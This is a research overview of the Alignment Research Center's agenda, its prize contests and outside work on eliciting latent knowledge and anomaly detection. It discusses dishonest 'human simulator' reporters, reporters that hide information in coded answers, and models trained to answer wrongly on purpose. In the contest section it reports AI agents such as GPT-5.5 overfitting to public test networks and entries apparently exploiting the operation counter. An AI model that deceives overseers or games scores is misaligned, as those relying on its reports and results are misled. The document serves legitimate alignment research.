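ARC says it found the details that made cumulant propagation competitive only because it had set out to beat sampling. The paper's experiments partly support this, since they show that the error shrinks with width only when these details are included. A team that never compared its estimates with sampling would have had little reason to look for them.

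Other researchers had also come close. In 2022 a group led by Fischer described how to apply the same kind of method to neural networks and trained small ones with it, but the group's error analysis covered only averages and covariances. So the main ingredients were available for about three years before anyone combined them in this form.

ARC's apparent speedup in 2025 has possible explanations other than the new goal. The 2026 paper's four joint first authors all joined the research after the 2022 paper, so the change of people may have helped. Random networks may also be an easier subject than the general theory of explanations that ARC had been working on, in which case any team that switched would have seemed to speed up. The judgement that 2025 was unusually productive is also ARC's own. But the 2026 paper did come out, with proofs and public code, about six months after ARC announced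 that it had a sketch of the result.

A measurable goal probably helps a small team more than a large one. Few people outside ARC knew the work well enough to criticize it, so for years its researchers had to rely on each other to judge ideas. Now one person with a computer can find out in a day that a method does worse than sampling. The risk is that the team chooses problems because it can measure progress on them. It has beaten sampling on random networks, but its safety plan depends on methods that work on trained networks.

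The goal also made the work easier to divide among researchers. In his overview for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Winer calls this kind of research "extremely parallelizable". For example, one academic could extend the results to transformers while another worked on a problem from condensed-matter physics, and each would need to know only their own field. He thinks ARC still learns something important from every new kind of system.

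The rest of the plan is harder to divide. Winer thinks the problem of real-world data could eventually provide self-contained tasks for academics, but it currently requires too much background. Anyone working out what a model should be aligned to would need to understand both ARC's methods and the wider field, and he knows of few people who do. ARC also can't yet give anyone a precise question about how to find and use structure in a trained network, because it lacks a fully worked example. Outsiders could therefore extend the base case in many directions while the step that decides whether the plan works stays with a few people. The 2026 paper is not evidence of a division of labour, since all six authors gave ARC addresses.

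### Christiano's two bets

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano reduces the plan to two bets. The first, a form of the no-coincidence principle, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. Someone simulating billiard balls might be surprised that they gather on one side of the table, but in essentially every such case people have eventually understood the reason well enough to predict the result. He sees no reason for neural networks to be fundamentally different, and thinks this bet is very likely to succeed.

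The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising facts by hand and usually managed to explain them the same way. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated behaviour, and Christiano hopes that it can find the explanations too, though he puts the chance of this at less than 50%. The record in mathematics partly supports this hope, but the people who discovered those facts were often trying to understand them, while gradient descent only lowers a loss.

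If both bets succeeded, ARC could estimate how often one chess program beats another from a given position using less computation than it takes to play the games. A program's estimated chance of winning would be lower in games where it wasn't trying to win, even though the explanation would contain no statement that it wasn't trying.

Some commenters thought ARC was aiming at the wrong thing. One argued that alignment is a relation between a model, the people it serves and their situation. Following an instruction literally can be helpful in one case and negligent in another, and the difference may depend on facts that aren't in the model's weights. The commenter accepted that explanations could show, for instance, whether a system had looked at data it shouldn't have. This objection limits what winning the two bets would achieve, but it doesn't count against the bets themselves. Winer partly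 agrees, since he calls the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

Another commenter asked why a model that games its tests would not learn to game the explanation too. Christiano replied that a loss based on an explanation, unlike one based on behaviour, would depend on how the model produces its behaviour and on what it would do in other situations. This is a good answer if the explanation is complete, but ARC has yet to show this even for a network with 432 weights.

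One reader thought the plan sounded like a bet that P = NP, which would mean any answer that is quick to check is also quick to find. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but had nothing to do with P = NP. He did not elaborate, but ARC wants to explain only what a known training process has already found, and it can watch that process, so it does not need to solve every search problem. In that discussion, he did not answer others who asked whether the method would work for models that keep learning after release or for large groups of agents, and whether compact explanations would help developers build more capable AI.

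Christiano's 10% estimate is the chance that ARC will find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, do the same for models trained on real-world data, and use the results to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%. These are guesses about his own project, but if they are roughly right, the effect would be unusually large for so few people.

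Christiano said it would take 6 to 12 months to find out whether the technical bet will fail, a period that ends between February and August 2027. He did not name a result that would count as failure. The AlgZoo challenge is the obvious test, because its networks are public and it is clear whether a method matches sampling on them. If ARC still can't explain a network with 432 weights by the summer of 2027, it will be hard to argue that explanations are about as easy to find as the networks.

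## Using prizes to bring in outside work

ARC has run three prize contests, each on a problem its own researchers were working on at the time. None required entrants to have a research background.

| | Latent knowledge, 2022 | Matrix completion, 2023 | White-box estimation, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Propose a way to train an honest reporter | Find a fast algorithm, or show that one is unlikely to exist | Estimate the average outputs of random networks |
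| Judging | ARC looked for counterexamples | ARC checked the mathematics | A numerical score, plus one prize per phase at ARC's discretion |
| Money offered | $5,000 to $50,000 per winner | $5,000 per problem | At least $150,000 in total |
| Money awarded | $274,000 | $1,500 | Not yet announced |
| Entries | 197 proposals | Number not published | 311 entrants in Phase 1 |

### Paying for proposals in 2022

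The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* set up the contest as another round of the builder-and-breaker game from the latent-knowledge report. Entrants proposed training strategies that handled every counterexample ARC had published. If ARC needed a new counterexample to defeat a strategy, the entrant won at least $5,000. A strategy that ARC had not considered could win $50,000 if it looked promising enough or took a new idea to break. ARC could also publish new counterexamples during the contest, which later entries had to handle.

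ARC wanted the contest to teach people about the problem, so it paid for good ideas even if it had already thought of them, and it offered to comment on rough outlines. *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*, a post that urged people to enter, mentions that ARC also feared good potential hires were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed.

In the first round, which ended in mid-January, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports $70,000 in awards to eight people, though it names only seven and lists Jacob Hilton twice. Sam Marks won the largest award, $20,000. Holden Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible because he was on ARC's board.

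The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a final count of 197 proposals, 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. The total of $274,000 almost certainly includes the first round, because the count covers both January and February and at least five first-round winners are on the final list. If so, about 167 of the proposals arrived in the last month.

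The most popular winning idea, which ARC credits to 16 entries, was to train the reporter by rewarding it for answers that are useful to another AI. This second AI might have to guess the predictor's internal numbers from the reporter's answers. If a thief has hacked the camera, the honest answer "the diamond is gone" helps it guess. A human simulator would answer "the diamond is safe" whether or not there was a theft, so its answer helps less.

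ARC's counterexample is a dishonest reporter that answers in code. The simplest code hides information in the choice of words, and developers could prevent this by allowing only "yes" or "no". But the reporter could still use a code that the second AI has learned, by making up answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the Moon. Developers could leave out irrelevant questions, but they would still have to ask whether someone has tampered with the camera, which people can't check either. The reporter would then give whichever answer carried the most information, true or not. ARC gave honourable mentions to versions that the simple codes could defeat, and full prizes to versions that only the harder counterexample could defeat.

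Marks was the only winner listed for another idea, requiring the reporter's answers to change smoothly. For example, a robber might put up a screen in front of the camera in each of ten thefts, faster each time. The screen shows a film of the room with the diamond in it. The camera catches the screen going up in the first nine thefts, but in the tenth it goes up between two frames. An honest reporter gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth thefts, because the diamond is gone in both, while a human simulator switches abruptly from "gone" to "safe". Training could penalise such jumps when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

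But a small change inside the predictor may represent a large change in the world. If the predictor stores what it knows as sentences, adding the word "not" could change its record of the diamond from safe to stolen. The honest reporter's answers would then change abruptly too, and the human simulator's might change more smoothly.

Some entries contained perspectives, tricks or counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most followed approaches it had already considered. No entry won more than $20,000. ARC's later work on heuristic explanations seems to have grown out of the consistency idea in its own report rather than a winning proposal. The contest therefore did more to spread understanding of the problem than to solve it.

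The contest may also have helped ARC hire. Hilton won $10,000 for one proposal and shared $5,000 with Holly Mandel for another. He probably joined ARC later that year, and he went on to run it. Beth Barnes of ARC Evals, who also joined in 2022, is on the final list for an entry with Nate Thomas. ARC has not said that the contest led to either hire, and it may already have known both of them.

The contest was hard to judge consistently. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) admitted to making "many fuzzy judgment calls" and applying slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected it had made mistakes but had no time to correct them. One entrant later argued that ARC's counterexample did not defeat their proposal, which had received an honourable mention. Credit was also hard to divide, since people discussed their ideas in public. In the comments on *ELK First Round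 Contest Winners*, the winner of an award for earlier work says he asked ARC to give a quarter of the money to Scott Viteri, because he thought he would have been about half as likely to have the idea without a comment of Viteri's.

An earlier contest, the AI Alignment Prize, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds, according to *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*. Its organisers thought a lack of prestige and the demands on their own time had held it back. In roughly six weeks, ARC received about twice as many entries as that prize did in all four rounds. But ARC offered far more money and gave entrants a specific problem with worked examples.

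### Two matrix problems in 2023

The 2023 contest had a precise question, so ARC could judge an answer as it would judge a mathematical paper. A symmetric matrix B is positive semidefinite (PSD) if vᵀBv is at least 0 for every list of numbers v. Every table of covariances has this property, because vᵀBv is then the variance of a weighted sum, and a variance can't be negative. The first problem in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for matrix completion problems* was as follows:

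- Given m entries of an n-by-n matrix, including the diagonal, decide in time Õ(nm) whether there is any way to fill in the rest so that the matrix is real, symmetric and PSD.

The symbol Õ means that the time may also include logarithmic factors. As a small example of the problem, suppose that four quantities each have a variance of 1. The first and second have a covariance of 0.9, as do the second and third, and the third and fourth. The first and fourth have a covariance of −0.9. No values for the two missing covariances can make this table PSD, because the three positive covariances force the covariance of the first and fourth to be at least 0.216. For 1,000 quantities and 5,000 known entries, ARC wanted an answer in around 5 million steps, apart from logarithmic factors. Standard methods take hundreds of millions of steps just to check a complete matrix of that size.

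The other problem was to find a PSD matrix that agrees with certain entries of AAᵀ, for a given matrix A, in the same running time. ARC offered $5,000 for each problem and kept each offer open for three months. It would also accept a proof that no such algorithm exists, even if the proof relied on an assumption from the literature. If a solution became a significant part of a paper, ARC would invite the winner to be a co-author.

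Nobody solved either problem. ARC gave three $500 awards for related results and analysis, one to Elad Hazan, one to Shalev Ben-David, and one shared by Som Bagchi and Jacob Stavrianos. Before closing the contest, ARC wrote in a comment on *Prizes for matrix completion problems* that the first problem probably had no solution as stated, and advised people not to start on it.

ARC still used the outcome to revise its goal. It had wanted an estimator whose guess for vᵀAAᵀv would be non-negative for every v, but according to *Matrix completion prize results*, it now expected this to be too hard to compute. It planned to require a non-negative guess for a particular v only when someone supplies a proof that vᵀAAᵀv is non-negative for that v. Eric Neyman had meanwhile proved that no fast estimator can meet a similar requirement along with ARC's others, unless two classes of problem that computer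 scientists believe to be different are the same.

Neyman's proof is much stronger evidence than a contest that nobody won. ARC concluded that it was probably not overlooking a simple solution, but that conclusion is reliable only if enough capable people tried, and $5,000 is not much for work that could fill a research paper. Still, the contest was cheap, and ARC learned something from it without assigning one of its few researchers to the problem.

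### A contest with a numerical score

In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited outsiders to improve on its estimates for random multilayer perceptrons. ARC ran the contest with AIcrowd, a platform for AI competitions. People anywhere could take part, but residents of areas under comprehensive sanctions could not receive prizes.

An entry is a program that receives a network's weights and estimates the average output of each neuron in the last layer over random inputs. Entrants may use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd's *ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* gives the scoring rule for each network:

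score = mean squared error × max(f, C/B).

C is the amount of computation the program used, B is the budget, and f limits the reward for using very little computation. The page originally set f at 0.5, but participants later worked with 0.1. Lower scores are better. A program with an error of 2 × 10⁻⁷ scores 2 × 10⁻⁷ if it uses its whole budget and 1 × 10⁻⁷ if it uses half. If a program goes over budget, the grader replaces its estimates with zeros. An entrant using ordinary sampling can't improve this score by taking more samples, because doubling the samples halves the error but doubles the computation.

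The organisers changed the networks in each round.

| Round | Neurons per layer | Layers | Operations allowed | Prizes for score | Prize for algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | None | None |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | $25,000, $10,000 and $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | About 2.2 × 10¹² | $50,000, $20,000 and $10,000 | $20,000 |

AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) also describes community prizes, typically of $500 to $5,000, for useful feedback and shared findings. AIcrowd was still re-evaluating the Phase 1 entries when Phase 2 opened. Phase 2 entries were due by 17 October 2026, and one participant said winners would be announced on 15 November. The results so far therefore come from public leaderboards and participants' reports.

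### What the entries showed

ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling. In the warm-up round, the leading entries seemed to combine versions of ARC's cumulant propagation with trained networks that refined its estimates. But in Phase 1, when the challenge networks had four times as many layers, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The organisers then made the challenge networks wider and shallower to help methods like cumulant propagation.

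If Wu and colleagues are right about how errors grow with depth, this change should cut the error of third-order cumulant propagation by a factor of about 500 between the two phases. The budget grew roughly in step with the size of the networks, so sampling could use about as many runs as before. The change makes sense if ARC wants ideas for its own approach, but it also makes Phase 2 an easier test of that approach. A win for a mechanistic method in Phase 2 would not show that ARC's approach can beat sampling on networks shaped like those in Phase 1.

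The best published entries in Phase 1 sampled more efficiently by using the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the output. A program can therefore account for the input's length exactly and sample only its direction. Several teams used the same set of 66,048 very evenly spread directions. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes one of these entries and reports a score of 1.55 × 10⁻⁷, about four times better than ordinary sampling. A later entry by Team Puffi reached 0.91 × 10⁻⁷, about seven times better.

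Team Puffi also produced what may be the most useful result for ARC, a mechanistic estimator described in *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026). It keeps ARC's third-order method and adds a compressed summary of the fourth-order cumulants. On 30 test networks, its error was 77% lower than that of ARC's third-order method and 48% lower than that of the fourth-order method, while using roughly 1/200th of the fourth-order method's compute. It was still about eight times less accurate than the evenly spread samples.

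Another discovery is harder to learn from. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that multiplying the estimates from covariance propagation by about 0.992 cuts their error by a factor of three. At this depth, the corrected method matches third-order cumulant propagation with 1/500th of the compute. Nobody has been able to derive the number, but a scoring rule rewards such a constant as much as an explanation.

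The Alignment Research Center (ARC) intends its prize for the best algorithm to reward new mechanistic ideas. In its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC says it is less interested in fine-tuned constants, heavy sampling and opaque code. It will probably start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for new ideas that made a large difference.

### AI-written entries and the operation count

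ARC encouraged entrants to use language models, partly to learn how much the models could contribute to a well-defined research problem. The models seem to have done much of the work. jamesrahenry, a security engineer who placed 133rd of 311 entrants in Phase 1, says that nearly every late write-up disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under human direction. One entrant, who published an 82-page report, never opened a code editor during the competition. These reports may not be typical, since only about 20 participants published their findings.

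The agents also found ways to raise scores without improving the method. During the warm-up, one participant noticed a sudden improvement in an entry that GPT-5.5 was working on and asked a different model to check it. GPT-5.5 had fitted the entry to the published test networks.

In Phase 1, AIcrowd ran every entry on 50 public networks and 50 private ones, and some entrants used many submissions to learn about the public ones. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed to an entry that used exactly the same number of operations on every private network but different numbers on the public ones. An organiser replied that a re-evaluation on entirely new networks would decide the prizes, so overfitted entries would be unlikely to do well.

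The program that counted operations was another weakness. ARC had warned from the start that entrants could hack it, for example by changing numbers in its memory, and had forbidden this. One participant found that it did not count some additions, which roughly doubled the number of operations an entry could use. The participant used this flaw, then reported it publicly and declared their top-ten score invalid.

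For much of Phase 1, the top two entries on the public leaderboard scored about 1,000 and 60 times better than the best published method. AIcrowd removed both in its final rescoring. jamesrahenry notes that AIcrowd did not explain how the entries worked, so their removal does not prove that they hacked the count.

AIcrowd tightened the rules for Phase 2. In Phase 1, entrants could run calculations outside the counting program, with a penalty based on how long the calculations took. The new rules ban this, limit teams to 10 submissions a day instead of 50, and combine automated checks with human review. AIcrowd also planned to fix other flaws that participants had reported and rescore the affected entries.

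### Choosing between open proposals and a score

Judging open proposals takes up the time of the people a small team can least spare. If ARC had spent an hour on each of the 197 proposals in 2022, the judging would have taken one person about five weeks, at a time when ARC had around two researchers. ARC could not have scored the proposals by computer because it had no formal definition of what a model knows. The prize money was about a fifth of ARC's total spending that year.

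With a numerical score, a team can accept thousands of entries and read only the most promising write-ups. Small improvements also count, whereas the matrix contest offered its full prize only for a complete solution. Someone still has to build the scoring system and keep closing loopholes, and three of ARC's five researchers are on the organising committee even though AIcrowd runs the contest.

More of the work comes before the contest, when the team has to turn its problem into one that a program can score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) took more than four years to go from its report on latent knowledge to this contest. ARC wrote in 2026 that its earlier prizes had "either been more pedagogical or less central to our agenda". Latent knowledge was the focus of its research in 2022, so "pedagogical" probably describes the purpose of the latent knowledge contest, and "less central" probably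 refers to the matrix problems.

Even the 2026 contest covers only the first step of ARC's plan, since its networks are random. Some participants asked for trained networks instead. ARC replied that a contest with trained networks would be harder to design, because entrants could train a predictor on many of them and do well without a mechanistic method.

Awarding prizes by score also gives entrants a reason to keep their methods secret. One participant looked through 1,405 graded entries in Phase 1 and found 864 that had beaten their own, nearly all without a published explanation. *A technique census of Phase 1* says that contribution prizes, unlike score prizes, reward publishing. In Phase 1, ARC put $40,000 into prizes for score and $10,000 into the prize for the best algorithm. An organiser who mainly wants ideas could reverse those proportions or require a clear write-up for every prize.

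## How other researchers took up the problems

Researchers outside ARC studied latent knowledge mainly by running experiments, which ARC's own report had avoided. Experiments can't test the full problem, because ARC wants a training method that works even when a model knows things people can't check, and researchers who can't check the answers can't tell whether the method worked. Every experiment therefore had to leave out part of the problem. Some researchers tried to separate what a model knows from what a person would believe, which is ARC's central question. Others used ARC's phrase "eliciting latent knowledge" for almost any way of getting hidden information out of a model.

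### Looking for truth without labels

A year after ARC's report, *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find what a model believes without using data on which answers are right. The researchers take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write it twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". For each version, they record the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. They then subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the answer word itself matters less.

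They then train a probe, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the probe gives p₊ to the "Yes" version and p₋ to the "No" version, its loss is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is 0 when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. The second stops the probe from answering 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. A low loss doesn't show whether a probe is tracking truth or its exact reverse, so the researchers scored each probe both ways and kept the better result.

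Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their bias towards particular answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the true answers gave 83.7%. Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. This cut the UnifiedQA model's accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect, which makes the result less impressive. The unusual text may have confused the model without leading it to say things it "knew" were false.

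Burns and colleagues said that ARC had posed a worst-case theoretical problem, while they were studying an empirical one. They used questions with known answers, assumed that truth corresponds to a single direction in the activations, and did not test models that actively deceive. They also expected few other features to be as consistent as truth. ARC's report gave a reason to doubt this, since a human simulator's answers are consistent too.

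*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023), a critique mostly from Google DeepMind, proved that a probe can have a CCS loss of 0 on every question without tracking which answers are correct. It can instead track any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it has an even number of letters. If the property holds, the probe gives 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version, and otherwise the reverse. A second theorem shows that any CCS probe can be converted into one that tracks an arbitrary property, with no change in a slightly corrected version of the loss.

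These theorems show that bad probes exist, but not that training produces them. The researchers therefore added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of film reviews and looked for a probe that could tell positive reviews from negative ones. Accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by their last word instead. In a more realistic test, each prompt included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion.

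In a subtler version, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always mislabeling those about companies because she dislikes capitalism. The researchers trained 50 CCS probes that differed only in their random starting weights. Nearly half gave Alice's wrong answer when the text was about a company, though they did well on other topics.

Alice plays roughly the part of ARC's human simulator, so this critique engages with the original problem, though the match is imperfect. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that where the prompt stated her opinion outright, a probe might just have checked whether the word "positive" appeared twice. Their experiments also didn't test knowledge that people lack, since anyone can read a film review. This matters less for a critique than for a proposed solution, because a method that fails on film reviews is unlikely to be safe on harder questions.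 Probes trained on correct labels did well in all their experiments, but people can't supply such labels for things they don't know.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) starts from the same weakness, that the most prominent remaining feature may not be knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect further consistency conditions to rule out only the crudest distractions, because a capable model can represent the beliefs of many people, and each person's beliefs will be fairly consistent.

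### Models that give wrong answers on purpose

EleutherAI made models whose answers differ from their latent knowledge under controlled conditions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained eight existing models on each of twelve sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. Each model answers correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and makes systematic mistakes when it contains the name Bob. For example, when the name is Bob, a model trained on addition problems accepts sums whose first digit is one too high, such as 25 + 14 = 49.

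The main test trained a probe on the easiest quarter of the questions with Alice's name and applied it to the hardest quarter with Bob's. The training data fit "what is true" and "what the model is about to answer" equally well. This keeps a central feature of ARC's problem, in which two reporters agree on everything in training and differ later.

The researchers scored probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random true example above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. The best probe scored 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. A probe trained to copy Bob's mistakes scored 0.53, and one trained on Alice's correct answers in her own prompts scored 0.87. The best method therefore closed about 75% of the gap between those two scores. When the questions did not get harder, it closed 89%.

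CCS did worse than this, closing 54% of the gap when it used only easy questions and 15% when it used all of them. Adding the harder questions made it worse, even though its main attraction was that it could learn from questions nobody can label. Probes on the middle layers tended to follow the truth, while those on later layers sometimes followed the model's output.

To make this possible, Mallen and colleagues left out most of what makes ARC's case hard. Their models had learned the relevant facts before a little extra training added the mistakes, so the models probably already contained a representation of the truth. The mistakes followed simple rules and depended on a name in the prompt. The training did not reward models for making their knowledge harder for a probe to detect.

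### ARC's vault as a computer program

Redwood Research stayed closer to the original story. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023), Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues wrote thousands of short programs in which a vault holds a diamond, and a "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code. Three measurements then check the contents' shine, their hardness, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints them. A robber might swap the diamond for an equally hard rock, while other code makes the vault report the wrong shine and print the wrong contents.

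A model learns to predict the measurements, and the task is to turn it into a detector that shows whether the diamond is really there. The detector can learn from 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 programs that are more complicated. In a tenth of the complicated programs, all three measurements indicate that the diamond is there when it is gone, but these programs aren't labeled.

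One technique, which Christiano helped to devise, uses failed attempts at tampering. If a robber fakes only two of the three measurements, the third disagrees with them, so the researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases. They hoped the probe would also detect cases where someone had faked all three.

| Dataset | Example of tampering | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Code fakes the diamond's properties | Four techniques beat the simple baselines |
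| Generated stories | An AI in a story fakes its profits for an auditor | Looking for failed tampering worked best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Unrelated edits leave the signs of the edit in question | Looking for failed tampering beat the baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on true answers |
| Function correctness | A wrong program passes all its tests | No technique beat the simple baselines |

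It is unclear how good the vault result is, because Roger and colleagues say in one place that their best techniques come close to a probe trained on the true answers and in another that they do not. The techniques did worse on the last two datasets, possibly because those datasets contain no clear evidence of failed tampering.

The benchmark covers only tampering with several measurements, and its creators argue that detecting this should be easier than eliciting arbitrary knowledge. They wrote the tampering by hand and did not train an AI to avoid detection, so the benchmark leaves out the search for plans that look good, which makes ARC's vault dangerous.

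Redwood's interest is weaker evidence of ARC's influence than Google DeepMind's critique, because Redwood has ties to ARC. Christiano helped with the benchmark, and Buck Shlegeris, one of its creators, now sits on ARC's board.

### Adopting the problem and borrowing its name

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 use ARC's phrase, but they differ in how much of the original problem they keep. The most direct continuation is a theoretical paper, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, in which Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) gave the problem a formal definition that they say the field had lacked. They use diagrams that show which variables affect which others and what each party can observe.

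In Friedl and colleagues' main example, developers train an AI on weather reports that list temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Nobody records sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it directly. One possible AI is honest and always gives its own best guess, while another gives whatever answer the developers would mark as correct. Both can get perfect marks in training and still disagree about the sunshine later. Friedl and colleagues prove that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest AI, even if all the feedback in training is correct.

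This makes ARC's argument about the direct translator and the human simulator more precise. It applies to idealised systems that act optimally however their environment changes, and it doesn't show how often ordinary training would go wrong. It also doesn't rule out methods that look at how a model computes its answers, which ARC had turned to in 2021.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) also uses ARC's two reporters. It proposes training a language model under a range of evaluators, from poor to good, and then asking it for answers that would satisfy an ideal evaluator. A natural counterexample is a model that extrapolates from the training evaluators to a very careful human instead of an ideal evaluator.

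*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) treats latent knowledge as an obstacle to any safety argument that relies on honest AI. It describes a predictor that expresses its beliefs in ordinary language, with different forms for "this is true" and "someone would say this". Developers could then ask about the diamond itself rather than what a person would say about it. The paper claims only a partial solution, because the method covers only beliefs the model can put into words.

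*Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona within a model. The persona can draw on the model's internal states when it answers. It resembles ARC's reporter and might turn into a human simulator in the same way.

In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The word never appeared in the training data or the prompts. They recovered it both with methods that treat the model as a black box and with methods that read the model's activations. This is useful practice at uncovering secrets, but it is less close to ARC's problem than its title suggests, because the secret is a single word that the researchers could check immediately.

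*MechELK* (2026) is further from ARC's question. One of its tests uses 817 questions that models tend to answer with popular falsehoods, but people already know the right answers. The paper describes EleutherAI's quirky data as one set of 1,200 questions, but there were twelve sets, so its results need careful checking.

The experiments suggest that simple probes can often recover facts that a model's output gets wrong, at least when the answers are known and the model isn't trying to hide them. None of the experiments tested a model that knows more than its examiners. The models were small by today's standards (EleutherAI's had at most 12 billion weights), so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

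### Anomaly detection without explanations

Outside researchers have tested mechanistic anomaly detection more than any other part of ARC's later work, but mostly without heuristic explanations. Mallen and colleagues fitted a multidimensional bell curve to their probes' outputs on Alice's easy questions and flagged questions that fell far from its centre. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an AUROC of up to 0.95.

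The detectors may have succeeded partly by picking up on the absence of "Alice", since every normal example contained that name. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave each of the two characters 16 names instead of one, and tested the detectors on names that were new to them. In a comparison using one of the models, this made detection worse or no better on every task but one.

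They tried many kinds of detector on two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The best averaged 0.94 on Mistral but 0.79 on Llama, and no detector worked well on every model and task. Detection was generally easier in arithmetic than in other subjects. The cases most relevant to ARC are those where Alice and Bob give the same answer, because the output looks normal and only the reason for it is unusual. On these, the same detector scored 0.93 on Mistral and 0.81 on Llama.

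These scores come from a setting where the detector could study the test questions in advance, without labels. Detectors without that advantage did somewhat worse, which matters because ARC needs to catch a dangerous anomaly the first time it happens. Johnston and colleagues think such methods may already help where mistakes have minor consequences, but not yet where the consequences are serious.

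A detector of this kind shows that a model's activations are unusual, whereas ARC wanted to know whether the usual explanation still accounts for the result. But the two approaches are closely related. ARC's method follows averages and covariances through a network by deducing them from the weights, and measuring them on samples instead makes it essentially ordinary outlier detection.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) moves closer to ARC's idea. It compares a new input with trusted ones by testing whether the model's behaviour on each depends on the weights in the same way. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, explains why this is difficult. Common tools for breaking a network into parts can show which features are active on an input, but they don't identify the mechanisms, which lie in the weights.

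### The small following for heuristic estimation

Far fewer outsiders worked on the mathematics of explanations itself. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in a survey of AI-safety research, estimates that the whole area has the equivalent of 1 to 10 full-time people. ARC's own team could account for most of them. Of the four outputs the entry lists, two are by Eric Neyman of ARC and one is Matolcsi's critique. The fourth, by John Dunbar and Scott Aaronson, studies wide neural networks as a test case for ARC's no-coincidence conjecture.

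The entry is a rough guide. Its newest identifiable item is from November 2025, so it misses the 2026 paper on random networks and the contest that followed. An estimate of full-time workers also doesn't measure how many people read the work or used an idea from it in passing. Citation counts would be rough too, because they would give a paper that borrows the phrase "latent knowledge" the same weight as one that tries to solve the problem.

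Gross, Agrawal, Chan and others did closely related work when they wrote proofs about a small transformer, but they sought guarantees rather than heuristic explanations. A visitor to ARC produced the heuristic explanation of the same network.

Outsiders who tried to apply heuristic estimation to other networks soon had to make choices that ARC had left open. Surprise accounting, for example, requires a measure of how surprising an explanation is. Suppose an explanation of a layer with 1,000 neurons specifies which pairs of neurons vary together. A yes-or-no choice for each pair could count as about 500,000 bits of surprise. If the estimator already has an option to track every pair, choosing that option could count as only 1 bit for the same calculation. Researchers could also measure how far the explanation changes the estimator's predictions, or how much computing time it adds, and these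 measures might favour different explanations.

### Why latent knowledge spread further

The most obvious difference is that anyone can follow the story of the vault, whereas following the work on explanations requires probability theory and some theoretical computer science. Christiano, Neyman and Xu's November 2022 paper opened with number theory, which gives a machine-learning researcher little idea of what to try on a network. In their 2024 paper on iterated expectations, Christiano and colleagues discuss their main motivation, understanding neural networks, in the seventh section.

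ARC published its post on anomaly detection in the same month as its 2022 number-theory paper. Both were part of the same agenda, but the post used the vault example and suggested experiments, and EleutherAI had tested a version of its approach within about a year. The paper seems to have led to much less outside work. Both came from the same small team at the same time, so ARC's reputation can't explain the difference. The post was both more plainly written and easier to test, so the comparison doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

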